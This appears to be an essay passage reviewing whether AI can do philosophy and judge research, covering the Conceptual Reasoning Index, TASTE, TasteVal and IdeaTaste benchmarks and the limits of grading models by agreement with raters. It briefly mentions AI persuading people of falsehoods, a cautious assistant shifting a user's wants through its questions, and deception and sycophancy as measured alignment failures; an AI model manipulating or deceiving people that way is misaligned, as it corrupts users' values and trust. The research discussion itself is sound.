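Dai worried mainly that AI could corrupt people's values before they reached the answers. Someone might deliberately use AI to persuade others of falsehoods, or a cautious AI that keeps checking with its user might accidentally change what the user wants through the questions it asks. The newsletter writer replied that people could also use AI to study this problem, and could put off the risky questions until they understood it. Any shortcut philosophers could use today should be easier to use with AI help.

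That reply works only if the assistant is good at philosophy. Dai pointed out that customers want technical ability, so companies may spend far more on it than on philosophical ability, and AI could then speed up technology more than the thinking needed to use it well. The newsletter writer guessed that the gap might shrink instead, because humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves AI more room to improve on them.

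In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI is reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, to do good philosophy, and that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a general way to check its answers. Developers train models on tasks whose answers they can check, but nobody can check an answer to a philosophical problem like Sleeping Beauty.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The acausal project's team has tried to get around this by grading arguments instead of answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three benchmarks that the team had built at Redwood Research with Anthropic.

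| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a written position | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give beliefs and preferences that are logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench capabilities | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

LMCA contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects that include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other researchers also rated some of them. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of them and then spent seven to eight hours discussing the results. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says the raters score each argument on seven dimensions, including its strength, its correctness and how central its target is to the position. A model's score is the correlation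 between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

The ceiling is 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. If the noise is random, a ceiling correlation of 0.85 implies that about 28% of the variation in the ratings is noise (1 − 0.85²), and no model could predict that part. The ceiling for the whole index is then

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

ACCoRD tests for contradictions. For example, the researchers ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second figure should never be higher than the first. The full set has nearly 14,000 such constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

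DTBench capabilities has 407 questions, mostly written by Oesterheld, about situations in which someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, but this shows only that it can work out what a theory recommends. Another 130 questions, about which theories a model favours, don't count towards the index, presumably because they have no agreed answers. So we can't infer from a near-perfect score whether a model would gradually come to favour causal decision theory, or whether it should favour it.

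As of August 10, 2026, the best overall score on LMCA was 73.6, give or take about two points, by Claude Opus 5. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling in about a year. If that is right, AI may be much more help with questions that can wait until late 2027 than with those people have to answer now.

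### Choosing between research proposals

A second benchmark from August is much less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This task is closer to a funder's job than rating an objection is, because it requires guessing which project would be worth doing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions based mostly on real research projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs.

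People found the task hard too. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not talked to that researcher. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, no better than chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which such a researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. People agree on these an estimated 77% of the time.

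Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Every other model scored within the range that guessing would often produce, including Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. A model that guesses on 92 comparisons will score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average.

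Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing. The models also showed biases that may be fixable. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

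Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals written for different questions.

A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The published timings support the ten-minute estimate, with two and a half hours of rating and discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might raise the scores of both people and models, so the benchmark measures first impressions better than considered judgement.

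### Where AI already does well

Models are much stronger when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

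The same contrast appears within safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced these failures significantly and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents were trying to improve. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

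Choosing a research question seems to be a separate skill from designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches.

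These results partly support Dai's fear that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. They don't show that the gap will last, since scores on conceptual reasoning are also rising.

### What agreement with a few raters can show

A model that reliably predicts Cooper's ratings could sort through thousands of objections and pass on the ones Cooper would have thought worth reading. A poor score is also useful, because a model that gives contradictory answers, or different answers when two proposals swap places, isn't ready to decide how anyone spends money.

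A high score is harder to interpret. Random noise in the ratings limits how high a model can score, but a model can raise its score by copying a bias that all the raters share. The LMCA raters work closely together, and Cooper and Oesterheld have spent years on acausal cooperation. They may judge arguments about decision theory very well, but agreement among colleagues can't show that. Ratings from capable philosophers who defend CDT would be a useful check.

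The method also penalises a model that is better than its raters. If the raters are right about 80% of a set of comparisons, a model that is right about all of them will score 80%, while one that always agrees with the raters, even when they are wrong, will score 100%. So as models' scores approach the maximum, these benchmarks will become less useful for deciding whether to trust models over people.

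A model's ratings can also correlate well with experts' ratings and still be inaccurate. Suppose experts rate three objections at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and a model rates them at 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is perfect, but the model rates the worst objection 40 points higher than the experts do. A funder deciding whether an argument is strong enough to act on needs accurate ratings.

Consistency also doesn't show that a model is right. A model that gives SIA a probability of 99% and its denial 1% is consistent, and so is one that reverses the two figures. Even a model that rated every objection correctly would still have to weigh them all to reach a conclusion. Philosophers have read the same papers on Newcomb's problem for decades and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

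People can eventually carry out two research proposals and see which was more useful, but nobody can test the doomsday argument that way. A partial check would be to test models on disputes that looked purely philosophical until a proof or an experiment settled them. Models' training data usually includes how such disputes ended, so researchers would need disputes that were settled after the training data ends.

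### Using AI before trusting its verdict

In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden recommends an organisation that would start using AI to investigate important questions. Finnveden also warns that people with poor judgement may settle on a bad view and lose the ability to notice that it is bad. The danger is greatest in subjects such as ethics, where there are few objective standards to correct them. *AI for AI for epistemics* adds that AI tools for this work will become easy to build, and getting people to trust the right ones will be the hard part.

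For now, asking AI for objections is safer than asking it for verdicts. A grantmaker who gets a new objection to ECL can read it and decide whether it is any good. An AI could also map a whole debate, with every reply to every objection, which would take human philosophers entire careers.

However, the map would soon be too big to read. If every argument has three replies, the map will contain nearly 89,000 arguments after ten rounds. Somebody has to choose which branches to follow, and a person who leaves that choice to the AI relies on its judgement about what matters, even if they write the conclusion themselves.
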